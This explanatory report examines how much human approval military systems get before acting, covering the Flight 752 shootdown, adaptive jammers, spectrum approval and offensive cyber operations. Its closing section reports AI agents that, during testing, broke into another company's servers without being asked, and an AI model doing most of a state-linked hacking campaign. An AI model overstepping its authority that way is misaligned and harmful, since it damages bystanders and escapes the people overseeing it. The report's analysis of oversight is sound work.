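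The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Iran's final accident report, quoted in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), states that the operator had to contact a coordination centre to verify a target and get permission to fire. Iran's earlier factual report also treated the launch as a breach of procedure, according to AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020).

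By the Iranian account, the operator classified the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56 and sent its details to the centre 23 seconds later. The message never reached the centre and does not appear in its recordings. He waited 20 seconds for permission, heard nothing and fired, then fired again 30 seconds later. The Canadian timeline lists no second attempt to reach the centre, even in the longer interval between the two launches.

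Three days later General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". This is the only figure for how long the operator believed he had, and it comes from his commander. It is hard to reconcile with the 43 seconds between classification and launch, unless it refers to the time left after the call failed. If the operator believed a cruise missile was coming, he had reason to hurry. The slow missile in the earlier worked example, flying at 300 m/s, would cross the Tor's range of 12 to 16 km in 40 to 53 seconds.

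The alert had put air-defence units at their highest level of readiness, with "fingers... hovering over buttons to fire", in Hajizadeh's words. He said the network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times and told every unit to watch for them. Global Affairs Canada thinks Iran had probably delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual. It thinks this delegation was very unlikely to have extended to the operator, and Iran says it did not.

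Iran rated the risk of misidentifying departing airliners as low and kept the airspace over Tehran open. The only safeguard that applied to Flight 752 was that the military had to approve each take-off, and it approved this one about 20 minutes before the missile launch. Someone in the military therefore knew that an airliner was about to leave, but it is unclear whether anyone told the missile units.

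### Where the Iranian account is disputed

Iran traces the error to the Tor's direction system, which was misaligned by 105 degrees after the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54. An airliner coming from the airport, which lay to the southeast, would then have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The factual report gave the error as 107 degrees. In its coverage of that report, the German broadcaster DW quotes the Iranian investigators as saying that the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain".

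The Canadian reviewers accept that the unit was probably misaligned, but they question how that happened and how much it explains. Such a short move should not normally require recalibration. The misalignment would not have changed the target's apparent speed or hidden its climb, although the reviewers did not know how well this model displayed altitude. They reject Iran's claim that the unit was on standby until five minutes before the airliner took off, because the rest of the air defence was on high alert.

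The standby claim matters because four other airliners had left the airport since 04:54. If the radar was on, those flights would also have appeared to come from the wrong direction, and the operator would probably have called his command about them. The reviewers conclude that the command missed several chances to notice the misalignment. If the operator did make those calls, the approval procedure may also have saved several airliners before it failed. However, the calls are inferred, and no published record confirms them.

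It is also uncertain why the last request failed, or whether the operator made it. Hajizadeh suggested a clogged network or jamming. The Canadian reviewers found no evidence of jamming or a cyberattack. They thought an overload was plausible but noted that an outage should have affected other units as well. They could not confirm that the operator had tried to call, and they found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without permission.

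Iran excluded the military's conduct from its accident investigation, so outsiders cannot check most of this. In *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021), the Transportation Safety Board of Canada objects that without knowing what Iran has changed, nobody can be confident that the error will not recur. Canada is not neutral either. It lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, was seeking reparations, and relied partly on classified information in its review. But its main criticism, that Iran blamed one operator and left out his superiors, is based largely on what Iran itself published.

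### When no approval arrives

The failed call near Tehran was a different problem from lack of time. Earlier detection or quicker reviewers can help when time is short, but not if the request never reaches a reviewer. If Iran's account is correct, the operator could have waited ten minutes and still heard nothing. The remedy also depends on what was overloaded. More reviewers would have shortened the queue if the centre's staff had too many requests, but they would not have helped if the network was full, because the requests would not have reached them.

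A force can prepare for a broken communication link better than for a sudden attack. It cannot know how much warning the next missile will give, but it can test its links every minute and automatically confirm that each request has arrived. The operator would then know whether the command centre was still considering his request or had never received it. A unit that loses its link could hand its sector to a neighbouring unit before a target appears.

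The approval channel on the *Vincennes* worked, and headquarters agreed to the attack within about a minute, so a rule against firing without approval would have changed nothing. Headquarters had no usable live data link to the ship and could judge only the ship's report that an F-14 was approaching. A stricter rule requiring someone to read the altitude from the combat system before launch might have saved the airliner. The check would have taken seconds and caught the false report of a dive, though Rogers might still have fired, given Crowe's objection.

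Both men also had to interpret silence. Rogers counted the airliner's failure to answer as a sign of hostility, but it was weak evidence, because the pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic control and not listening to the distress frequency. The Iranian operator in Tehran heard nothing back from the centre and concluded that he had to decide alone. The centre had never received his question, so its silence was no evidence about the aircraft.

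Iran's procedure required the operator to get permission before firing, but he was able to launch without it. The software around an AI agent could enforce such a rule by withholding the launch command until approval arrives, as some proposed designs do. However, a real missile may get through while the unit waits. If shooting down an airliner and letting a missile through would do equal harm, and holding fire always lets the missile through, the unit should hold whenever the target is more likely to be an airliner than a missile. If another battery might still stop the missile, the unit should hold even when a missile is somewhat more likely. The Iranian unit was beside an open international airport, and airliners had been taking off all morning, so an unidentified target was probably an airliner, although the warnings of cruise missiles would have made this hard for the operator to see.

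Commanders are likely to want an exception for self-defence, as Patriot batteries had in 2003. Rogers believed the aircraft was attacking his ship, so the exception would have covered him. It might have covered the Iranian operator too, because attackers usually try to destroy air-defence units first. Without the exception, an enemy who jams the approval channel can stop a unit from firing.

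## Jamming and counter-jamming: approving electronic attack

An enemy who jams a missile unit's approval channel is practising electronic warfare, the fight over radio waves and other electromagnetic signals. Armed forces need these signals to talk, navigate and find targets. They listen for enemy transmissions to identify and locate their sources, attack the enemy's receivers, and protect their own.

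Jamming is one way to attack a receiver. IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* describes the main methods. A spot jammer puts all its power on a single frequency, which works if its operator knows which one the radar uses. A barrage jammer covers many frequencies at once but is weaker on each. A deception jammer records the radar's own pulses and sends back altered copies, so the radar shows a target at a false distance or speed.

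A jammer may have to change its signal faster than anyone can approve the change. People therefore mostly review limits in advance (which frequencies, where and when) and leave the choices within those limits to the crew or the equipment. A jamming mistake may seem less serious than a mistaken missile launch, because a jammed radar normally recovers when the jamming stops.

### How long a new countermeasure took

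Older radars could transmit only the signals their circuits were built to produce. An aircraft's receiver compares incoming signals with a stored library of known radars, and the aircraft responds with a countermeasure that programmers prepared beforehand. When an enemy introduces a new signal, someone has to update the library. Route Fifty's *DARPA seeks 'smart jammer' technology for combat* (2011) describes the traditional first step as recording the signal and taking it back to a laboratory. Programmers then wrote an update, testers tried it out, and ground crews loaded it onto the aircraft.

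For *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) asked specialists how long each step took.

| Step | Best case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | 24 hours | Days to months |
| Analyse the signal | 1 hour or less | 1–4 days |
| Assemble intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month |
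| Update the library | Within 1 week | 6 months |
| Test the update (F-16) | 9 months | 12 months |
| Load it onto the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours |

These are estimates from interviews, since nobody timed the process. The testing figures probably describe full software updates, because the whole process takes at least several weeks according to another part of the study. Emergency changes to the library go faster, partly because they often reuse existing intelligence. In 2024, an official told Breaking Defense that sending data from the front to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, which had the most people working on it, was still the right near-term approach.

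This cycle was slow, but it included a lot of human review. Analysts identified the signal, and testers examined the countermeasure before any aircraft used it in combat. A jammer that devises its own response in flight skips both checks unless someone adds them back.

The pressure to skip them comes from software-defined radars, which can change their waveform (the shape and timing of the signal) within seconds or from one pulse to the next. Vedula and colleagues concluded that the Air Force would have to reprogram its equipment in seconds to minutes to keep up. According to The National Interest, electronic warfare officers aboard two American jamming aircraft, the Prowler and the Growler, could already analyse an unknown signal in flight and find a way to jam it, but the result depended on the individual officer's skill.

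### Jammers that devise their own response

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started two programmes to automate this work. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) dealt with radio communications. At its launch, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA pursues electronic warfare machine learning technology* (2010) reported that the targets included battlefield radios and the mobile phones that insurgents used to set off roadside bombs. Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) followed in 2012 and dealt with radars.

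DARPA describes ARC as a process that the equipment carries out in flight. The software separates an unknown radar signal from the friendly, neutral and hostile signals around it and estimates the threat the radar poses. It builds and transmits a signal to counter the radar, then monitors the radar's behavior to assess whether the countermeasure worked.

The companies that built the systems reported successful tests, though both had an interest in the result. Lockheed Martin (2016) said that BLADE detected and countered new communication threats "in minutes, not months" during flight tests. In Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*, BAE Systems' programme manager said that ARC had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, but he gave no response time.

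If Lockheed Martin's figure of "minutes" is accurate, an operator might have had time to review a newly devised countermeasure before its first use, checking which signal the software had picked out and which frequencies the response would cover. Devising a countermeasure takes longer than adjusting it from pulse to pulse, so a person may be able to approve a new countermeasure even when nobody can approve each adjustment. But an aircraft that a missile radar is already tracking might not have those minutes.

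Vedula and colleagues distinguish adaptive systems from cognitive ones. An adaptive system handles variations that its designers anticipated, such as a known radar with a damaged antenna. A cognitive system uses machine learning to keep learning while it operates, and could in principle counter a radar that isn't in any library of known radars. Based on research they did in 2021, they rated cognitive systems as only moderately mature because nobody had yet fielded the algorithms and trained them on substantial real-world data.

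Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this technology has reached front-line units by 2026. DARPA lists BLADE as complete on its programme page. A contractor quoted in Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* said Block 2 of the US Navy's shipboard electronic warfare programme was designed to deal with adaptive radars, but a system can do that without learning in use. Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, predicted in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that the DARPA technology would be available in five to ten years. He would not discuss schedules or test methods because the subject is sensitive.

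### Who may jam, and who can stop it

In American joint operations, the commander gives one authority control over spectrum use. Units ask permission to transmit, a staff cell combines their requests into a single plan, and the units carry it out with some freedom to adjust. The commander can leave jamming decisions to lower levels while keeping control of the limits.

Much of that control lies in the restricted frequency list. An older US Army manual, *The Joint Restricted Frequency List*, describes it as a list of frequencies, tied to times and places, that friendly jammers must avoid. The Army training text *Control Mechanisms* explains its categories:

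- Taboo frequencies are off limits, though a commander may lift the ban for a set period. They include channels for distress calls, air-defence warnings and medical evacuation.
- Protected frequencies are the ones friendly forces use for a particular operation.
- Guarded frequencies belong to the enemy, but friendly intelligence is listening to them.

The categories can conflict with what a unit needs in battle. When jamming and friendly communications need the same frequency, another Army text, *Ew Estimate And Annex*, leaves the decision to the commander.

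Peacetime rules are stricter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Performing Electronic Attack in the United States and Canada* (2011) covers tests, training and exercises. For frequencies that need national coordination, a unit must submit its request 60 days before it wants to start. Outside the military's own electronic warfare ranges, civilian regulators do not recognise jamming as an authorised use of the spectrum, so a unit may jam only if it causes no harmful interference to authorised users.

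The order to stop jamming is "cease buzzer". The Joint Chiefs accept four reasons for ending an approved exercise: danger to aircraft, harmful interference, the risk of revealing secrets, and the jamming unit's own decision. In combat, a headquarters can also keep on-off control, ordering the start and end of each jamming mission. The table groups these checks by when they happen.

| When | Check | What a person decides |
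|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | Clearance request | Whether a unit may jam these frequencies in this area at this time |
| Before the mission | Restricted list | Which frequencies jammers must avoid |
| Before the mission | Testing | Whether a countermeasure is fit for use |
| During the mission | On-off control | When jamming starts and stops |
| During the mission | Change to the list | Whether to protect another frequency or release one |
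| During the mission | Cease buzzer | Whether to stop at once |

Every check during the mission depends on a working link to the jammer, and the jammer can break that link. Vedula and colleagues cite a trade report that an aircraft's electronic warfare equipment has been known to block the aircraft's own radio. The Army manual puts the channels for stop-buzzer calls on the taboo list, so an order to stop is more likely to get through.

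### A thousand choices a second

Suppose an aircraft faces a radar that transmits 1,000 pulses a second and changes its waveform with every pulse. The jammer has to choose a new response every millisecond, or 600,000 times in a ten-minute mission.

At 10 seconds a review, the earlier formula gives

1,000 choices per second × 10 seconds = 10,000 reviewers

Even 10,000 reviewers would not help, because each decision would arrive 10,000 pulses late. Human review would be too slow even for a much slower radar. Chain Home, the British radar of 1938, transmitted 25 pulses a second, according to Vedula and colleagues. That leaves 40 milliseconds between pulses, which is still much shorter than human reaction time.

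A person can approve the limits instead. The approval might allow jamming between 9.2 and 9.6 GHz, except for a narrow slice that a friendly ship's radar uses. It might apply only from 02:00 to 02:10, while the aircraft is inside a marked area and transmitting below a set power. If a staff officer spends an hour on these limits, that averages 6 milliseconds for each choice the jammer makes, but the whole hour goes to the few questions that a person can answer in time.

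Before each transmission, a simple program checks the proposed frequency, position, time and power against the limits and blocks anything outside them. It only has to compare a few numbers, so it can keep up with the jammer. The program should be separate from the software that learns, because otherwise the jammer could learn to bypass the limits or an update could change them by accident.

This is delegated authority, and it is sound only if the limits rule out most harmful choices. Limits on frequency, place, time and power do this well because equipment can measure each of them without interpreting what the enemy is doing. A limit such as "jam only hostile radars" is much weaker because software has to decide which radars are hostile, and it may be wrong, as Patriot's was when it classified a British Tornado as a missile. Measurable limits will not protect a civilian radar operating inside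 the approved band and area unless someone has put its frequency on the list of those not to be jammed.

The list can also go out of date. Military Embedded Systems' *From single-band fragility to adaptive spectrum control* (2026) argues that conditions in the spectrum often change within minutes, so frequency plans made before a mission are inadequate. The article is about keeping radios working, but a jammer has the same problem when a friendly unit switches to a channel that isn't on its list. Short approvals help because a jammer whose permission expires at 02:10 stops then, even if a failed link keeps it from receiving orders.

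### What the limits protect

Unintended harm from jamming is likely to fall most often on one's own side. Jamming can cut off a friendly unit calling for help or hide an incoming attack from a friendly radar. In a civilian area, it can interfere with airliners' navigation and communications. The Joint Chiefs put GPS jamming under a separate manual, and safety of flight comes first on their list of reasons to stop jamming.

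Jamming also reveals information to the enemy. Once a jammer uses a new technique, the enemy can record it and start developing a countermeasure, just as American analysts do with enemy signals. A commander may therefore want to save the best technique for a more important mission. A jammer that picks whatever works best against the radar in front of it could reveal that technique against a minor target. It could also block an enemy channel that friendly intelligence was monitoring, which is why guarded frequencies are on the list.

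The risk of escalation is harder to express as a frequency limit. Vedula and colleagues note that activity in the spectrum has served as an early sign of approaching combat. A government whose early-warning radar is suddenly jammed might conclude that an attack has begun and fire first. A commander can forbid jamming near such a radar, but only if the staff know about the radar and think of the danger in advance.

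DARPA's ARC and BLADE designs would not detect most of these harms by themselves. They measure a countermeasure's effect by the visible response of the radar or radio under attack. That response shows whether the jamming worked, but not whether it kept an ambulance crew from getting through or alarmed a foreign government. A person has to supply information about these risks before the mission or notice the harm while it is happening.

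### The argument over full autonomy

Tilghman argued in AFCEA's magazine that electronic warfare is a good place to use autonomous AI. He said that his systems did not control lethal weapons, that people could correct a bad decision almost immediately, and that the risk of not using the systems was very high. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has long reflected a similar view by exempting some non-lethal electronic attack on equipment from its special senior review.

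His case is strong when applied to the choice of waveform, because a jammer that needs approval for each pulse cannot protect the aircraft. If the radar is guiding a missile, the delay could kill the crew.

The claim about quick correction is less convincing. Someone has to notice the mistake before anyone can correct it, and a unit that has lost its radio cannot easily report the loss. Stopping the jammer restores the signal, but it does not make a revealed technique secret again or undo what happened while a pilot had no navigation. Even Tilghman, who managed the programmes he was defending, limited his claim to autonomy "within the right constrained profile". He and a cautious commander might therefore disagree mainly about how tight the limits should be.

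Machine learning gives the commander reasons to keep tight limits on jamming systems. Vedula and colleagues warn that copies of the same system on different aircraft could learn different things, so that one classifies a signal as a threat and another does not. They expect aircraft flying together to share data, which should keep the differences small. A jammer on a test range may also learn to recognise quirks of the testers' equipment and then perform worse against a real enemy. Training data from real operations are scarce, often of poor quality and mostly unlabelled.

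A system that learns in use also changes after its approval. The officer who signed the limits relied on tests of an earlier version, and by the end of a long mission the jammer may respond differently to the same signal. Limits on frequency and place still hold because they do not depend on what the jammer has learned. But any approval that relies on the jammer to choose suitable responses becomes less reliable over time. A force could therefore freeze learning during missions and test each new version on the ground, though it would lose some of the speed that cognitive systems are meant to provide.

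It makes sense to let the jammer choose waveforms within the approved limits. If the aircraft is in no immediate danger, a person should also approve the first use of any countermeasure newly generated by the software, because a delay of a few minutes would do little harm and the technique may be worth keeping secret. An aircraft under attack needs standing permission to protect itself, but its commander can still limit that permission, for example to the band of the radar tracking it.

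### Automating the approval of spectrum

Reviewing limits works only if someone has time to do it, and in the United States the paperwork for using the spectrum is slow. In June 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, opened a $2 million competition to speed it up. According to DIU's *Project Spectrum Strike*, authorisation, including frequency licensing and equipment certification, can take 75 to 180 days. DIU wants to cut that to less than five days, and the target for the final round was under 96 hours.

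The project covers permission to operate radios, drones and other transmitters, not orders to jam an enemy. It still matters for jamming because people normally catch conflicts between military transmissions and civilian users during frequency approval. Military units also want equipment approved quickly, and a September 2026 Pentagon memorandum calls for faster approval of counter-drone systems.

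Under DIU's design, AI agents read the application forms, apply each agency's rules and use a physical model of how radio waves spread to estimate interference. The software approves low-risk requests and flags risky ones for a person. Units could submit routine requests with one click, using a library of activities that officials have already approved. DIU wants people on the loop, without what it calls "persistent human-in-the-loop bottlenecking". Live demonstrations with a simulated Army brigade were scheduled for 25 August 2026 at Fort Carson, Colorado.

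DIU's most demanding requirement is that the software never miss a critical danger to flight safety or satellite navigation. Testing cannot prove that the software meets it. If the software catches all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). The test would also need many realistic dangers in the brigade's data to be informative, and that data might not include a rare combination of terrain and equipment.

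Software can avoid misses by flagging almost every request, but then requests queue for human review again. DIU sets no numerical limit on false alarms, although it scores how well each entry automates low-risk approvals. Contractors therefore have to balance misses against false alarms, and the right balance depends on what happens to a flagged request. If a specialist can clear a false alarm in twenty minutes, a force can tolerate many of them.

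Five days is a long time compared with the minute a missile crew has or the millisecond a jammer has. DIU blames the present delay on manual, sequential paperwork and disconnected databases. Software could fix these problems without taking over the decision. An agent could fill in the forms, run the interference model and bring the result to an official in the first hour, leaving days for human review. If there are still too many requests for officials to examine each one closely, they could approve standard types of request and check a random sample of the software's decisions, including some it marked as safe.

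## Approving offensive cyber operations: Glowing Symphony and the 2018 change of authority

In an offensive cyber operation, attackers break into someone else's computers to disrupt or destroy what is on them. They usually choose when to strike, so officials can review the plan for days or weeks. The best-documented American case is Operation Glowing Symphony, a 2016 campaign in which US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, attacked the propaganda network of the Islamic State group (ISIS). Human operators, not AI agents, ran it under approval rules that President Barack Obama had set in 2012. President Donald Trump replaced those rules in 2018 to make approval faster.

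### What can go wrong

Suppose ISIS stores its videos on a rented server in a neutral country, and a local clinic keeps its appointments on the same machine. An operator who wipes the machine also erases the clinic's appointments, and the neutral government may treat this as an attack on its territory. If another American agency was reading the server's traffic to find recruiters, it loses that source. A tool that copies itself can spread to computers that nobody meant to attack. ISIS, or a state that feels threatened, may retaliate against American companies that had no part in the decision.

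Obama's rules covered most of these dangers. The White House set them out in *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive better known as Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. The directive warns that even subtle operations can have effects far from the intended target. It also required officials to weigh intelligence gains and losses, the risk of retaliation, the stability of the internet and relations with other countries.

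### The 2012 rules

Under PPD-20, a department planning an operation first had to coordinate it with others, such as the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. They could take policy disputes to a working group, then to the Deputies Committee (the second-ranking officials of the main departments) and then to the Principals Committee (cabinet members). The United States also needed consent from any country where it expected the operation to have effects, unless it was acting in self-defence or the President had authorised an exception.

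The President had to approve any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which meant loss of life, retaliation, or serious damage to property, foreign policy or the economy. The head of the department that wanted to run the operation judged whether such consequences were likely, and so whether the operation needed the President's approval.

The rules had a fast track called an Emergency Cyber Action. If there was no time to ask the President, a department head could order a cyber operation against an imminent threat or an ongoing attack, as long as it was meant to be nonlethal, did no more than necessary and was unlikely to have significant consequences. The department head had to report it as soon as feasible. The fast track covered only defence, so a brief chance to attack an ISIS server would not have qualified. Commanders could also use cyber operations that the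 President had already approved as part of a wider military action, if they had coordinated them beforehand.

### How Glowing Symphony won approval

Cyber Command wanted to stop ISIS from producing and spreading propaganda, and to time the operation to support the offensive in Mosul. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, a partly declassified review, describes the approval process. The planners had to assemble a "strike package" of four documents:

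- an assessment of the intelligence that the operation would gain or lose
- an assessment of its political and military effects
- a legal review
- the plan itself, called a concept of operations.

The planners sent the plan to other agencies and briefed Pentagon policy officials and the State Department by video. A planning conference settled some of the agencies' concerns. A targeting board then confirmed that ISIS was a valid military target, and the package went to the Justice Department. Some agencies still formally objected at the end of this process.

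Meetings between senior leaders resolved some of the objections. Cyber Command's commander took the rest to the Secretary of Defense. The Deputies and Principals Committees met several times and changed the plan, and the operation finally went ahead in the form they had agreed on.

Government censors removed the names of the objecting agencies, their main concerns and most of the dates, so readers cannot calculate how long approval took. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018) does date the authorisation to late 2016. The agencies may have objected over lost intelligence or whom to notify. Cyber Command stressed both in its lessons, and CyberScoop reports that it often clashed with the intelligence community during the operation. The objections were probably not about expected damage to bystanders, because the planners had estimated that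 there would be no collateral effects.

Cyber Command gave two different accounts of how the delay affected the operation. It wrote in one passage that the time spent on the objections had prevented it from doing something, now censored, "as originally designed", but elsewhere that officials had resolved the objections while preserving the timing and tempo needed for the desired effect. Both can be true if the lost part was not essential. Quoting only the first passage makes the review look more harmful than Cyber Command judged it to be.

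Inexperience probably added to the delay. Cyber Command had used the procedure for taking an objection to the Secretary of Defense only once before. In C4ISRNET's *What new documents reveal about Cyber Command's biggest operation* (2020), Michael Martelle of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, said that many of the frameworks "were formed in theory". An official quoted in the same article put the command's offensive operations over about a decade at fewer than two. The delay is therefore a poor guide to how long a practised staff would need.

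### How it ran

The initial approval covered 30 days. Cyber Command reported that its teams hit only approved targets and met nearly all of their performance measures. It concluded that the operation had taken up ISIS's time and resources and temporarily disrupted its media, but it could not yet tell whether the damage would last. In a second assessment after 120 days, it also judged the operation a success, according to The Washington Times (2020). Both assessments were Cyber Command's own. The National Security Archive compared the records with outside research on ISIS's online activity and found partial, preliminary support for them.

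The long review missed at least one flaw in the plan. The planners had expected to capture data from ISIS servers, but the command could not handle the terabytes that came in, according to a press account in the National Security Archive's collection.

Targets that appeared during the operation caused more trouble, because officials had approved a fixed list and ISIS could rebuild elsewhere. The cyber teams proposed giving allies the details of these "aim points of opportunity" so that the allies could attack them instead, according to C4ISRNET's *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). An ally might be able to act sooner, but its attack could still destroy a source that an American agency was using, so the targets would still need to be checked.

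Cyber Command called the meetings and briefings extremely time-consuming and asked for a quicker way to settle objections, so that it could go after moving targets. It also wanted to raise policy concerns with senior officials throughout planning, alongside the technical checks. But it recommended testing the new procedures in future operations before anyone considered delegating more authority.

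### The 2018 change

In August 2018, less than two years after Glowing Symphony began, Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), whose text the government has kept secret. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's general counsel said that the memorandum allows the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes the Pentagon and Cyber Command as able to start some operations under it without first asking the White House.

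The same month, Congress used the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019 to class clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity. This meant they were not legally covert action, which needs a written finding by the President. The act also authorised the military, at the President's direction, to disrupt ongoing cyberattack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

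Another layer of command had already been removed. In 2016 Cyber Command was under US Strategic Command and briefed it on the agencies' objections. *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) points out that Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018.

Supporters of the change say it removed needless delay. In WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, a White House cybersecurity official claims that the new process is much quicker. He worked for the administration that made the change, and nobody has published approval times from before and after the change. CyberScoop reported in 2018 that defenders of PPD-20 valued the old process because it took into account all the possible repercussions of an attack.

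Delegation leaves more of that judgment to the Pentagon, although much of the harm from a mistake may fall on diplomats and intelligence agencies. Congress had trouble checking how the Pentagon would use its new authority because lawmakers waited more than 17 months to see the memorandum. After reading it, Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat, said he was more confident that the necessary checks were in place. His view deserves some weight because he had read the text, but he was judging the rules, and outsiders have no record of how often operations under them went wrong.

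In 2022 the Biden administration reviewed the delegation and considered giving the State Department more say. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, objected that adding oversight "in the midst of the execution phase" would endanger national security, according to SC Media's *Reduced DoD cyber oversight criticized*. His objection is reasonable once an operation has begun, but it has little bearing on consulting more agencies during months of preparation.

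### The rules in 2026

The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) argues that the US national cyber strategy of March 2026 treats offensive operations as routine, and describes it as a continuation of policy since 2018. As the United States runs more operations, it has more chances to disrupt another party's. CFR's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran* (2026) argues that the United States will need allies for access and coordination as it expands its offensive operations.

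In August 2026, when NSPM-13 was still the model for approving military operations, Trump signed a separate memorandum that lets vetted private companies attack foreign cybercriminals under government control. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a legal analysis, finds that the new memorandum's approval process resembles NSPM-13's in many respects. Officials at the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation in writing, and a company must stop immediately if it accidentally hits an American target or exceeds the approved limits, according to Mondaq's *License To Hack* (2026). The two departments had 60 days, until about 11 October, to write the detailed procedures.

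Written approval of each operation is an audit before execution. The stop rule is a weaker check because the company conducting the attack may be the first to notice a mistake.

### Three clocks

A cyber operation has three stages, which take different amounts of time. The lengths below are approximate, and a campaign such as Glowing Symphony repeats the last stage for weeks.

| Clock | What happens | Usual length | What an AI agent can shorten |
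|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Find the target, gain access, build and test the tools | Months | Much of the technical work |
| Approval | Write the strike package, hear objections, decide | Days or weeks | The drafting, but little of the negotiation |
| Execution | Send commands and respond to what happens | Seconds or minutes per action | The operator's reaction time |

Preparation takes longest when the attacker starts without access or tools. Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA* relays comments from CNN by Andrew Schoka, who worked at Cyber Command during the 2020 election, on a Pentagon order issued about five weeks before the 2026 midterms. Schoka said the command's work against election interference takes months of planning and coordination, and he feared that starting so late could limit its effect.

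AI agents are likely to shorten this period most. Executive Gov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* reports an August 2026 claim by Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber force. He said that agents now do reconnaissance and develop exploits (ways to use a software flaw to break in) in minutes and seconds, work that once took months or years. He was arguing for faster defences and gave no measurements. An agent may still have to wait for events at the target, such as an administrator logging in.

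Faster preparation can make an approval process seem slower even if it takes exactly as long as before:

delay caused by review = approval time − preparation time left when review starts

Review delays an operation only if approval takes longer than the preparation that remains when the strike package is sent out. Suppose a team needs 90 days to prepare, sends out its package on day 60 and gets approval 14 days later. It still has 16 days of work left, so the review causes no delay. If an agent cuts preparation to three days and the package goes out on day 2, approval arrives on day 16, after the team has waited 13 days. Its commander will notice the wait, although the operation is ready 74 days earlier than before.

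An agent could also shorten approval by drafting the four documents. This would matter because Glowing Symphony's political-military assessments strained staff at several agencies. But an agent cannot decide for an intelligence agency whether an operation is worth losing a source, and it may not know that the source exists.

### When waiting loses the target

The claim that review gives up the initiative is weak when the target stays put. Planners can bring in the other agencies as soon as they have chosen a target, as Cyber Command recommended after Glowing Symphony. Waiting is risky because the enemy may fix the flaw that let the attacker in. If the chance of that is 1% a day, the attacker will lose access during a 13-day wait about 12% of the time. That loss matters less if an agent can regain access in three days.

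It is much stronger when the target moves. If ISIS changes servers every week and each new server needs a two-week review, approval will always come too late. Officials could instead approve a class of servers in advance. PPD-20 similarly asked for decisions broad enough to guide later proposals with the same risks. An approval might cover any server that holds the same ISIS files, is in a country that has already agreed, and has no other users.

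Such limits are harder to enforce than the frequency limits on a jammer. Software can compare files reliably, but it may get a server's location wrong or fail to detect that a clinic uses the same server. If any condition is in doubt, the agent should stop and ask a duty officer who can reach the other agencies quickly. Sometimes the target will be gone before the officer answers. That is usually tolerable for propaganda, since ISIS will have to put the videos somewhere else, but it could be serious if the server controls an attack on a hospital.

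The US Army is already working out which cyber tasks its agents can do without a human check. Its cyber command set up a task force in April 2026 to build agents that help secure, defend and attack networks. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said in October that all of the agents' work still had "a human in the loop", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He also described human teams that check the agents' work daily. If that is the only check, nobody audits the agents' actions before they are carried out.

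Eubank said that none of the agents had yet strayed and that the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Good conduct on the Army's own network is useful evidence for letting agents do more there, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave in an attack on a foreign server, where the machines are unfamiliar and a mistake can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

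## AI agents in real intrusions, 2025 and 2026: how fast humans noticed and acted

In 2025 a spying group let an AI agent do most of its hacking and kept a few decisions for people. In 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers without being asked. Neither case was a military operation, but they provide figures for how much agents do between human decisions and how long people take to notice and stop them.

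### A spying campaign with four to six human decisions

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state. A few of the attacks succeeded.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the choice of data to take. At its busiest, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second, so each human decision covered hundreds of requests or more.

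These are the company's own estimates, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check. If they are roughly right, an operator can run a working cyber campaign with about five checkpoints. Five may not be enough for safety, because the group kept the checks that served its own aims and had no reason to add one where a mistake would hurt only a bystander, such as a clinic that shares a server with the target. A military force that copied the arrangement would have to add checks that protect bystanders.

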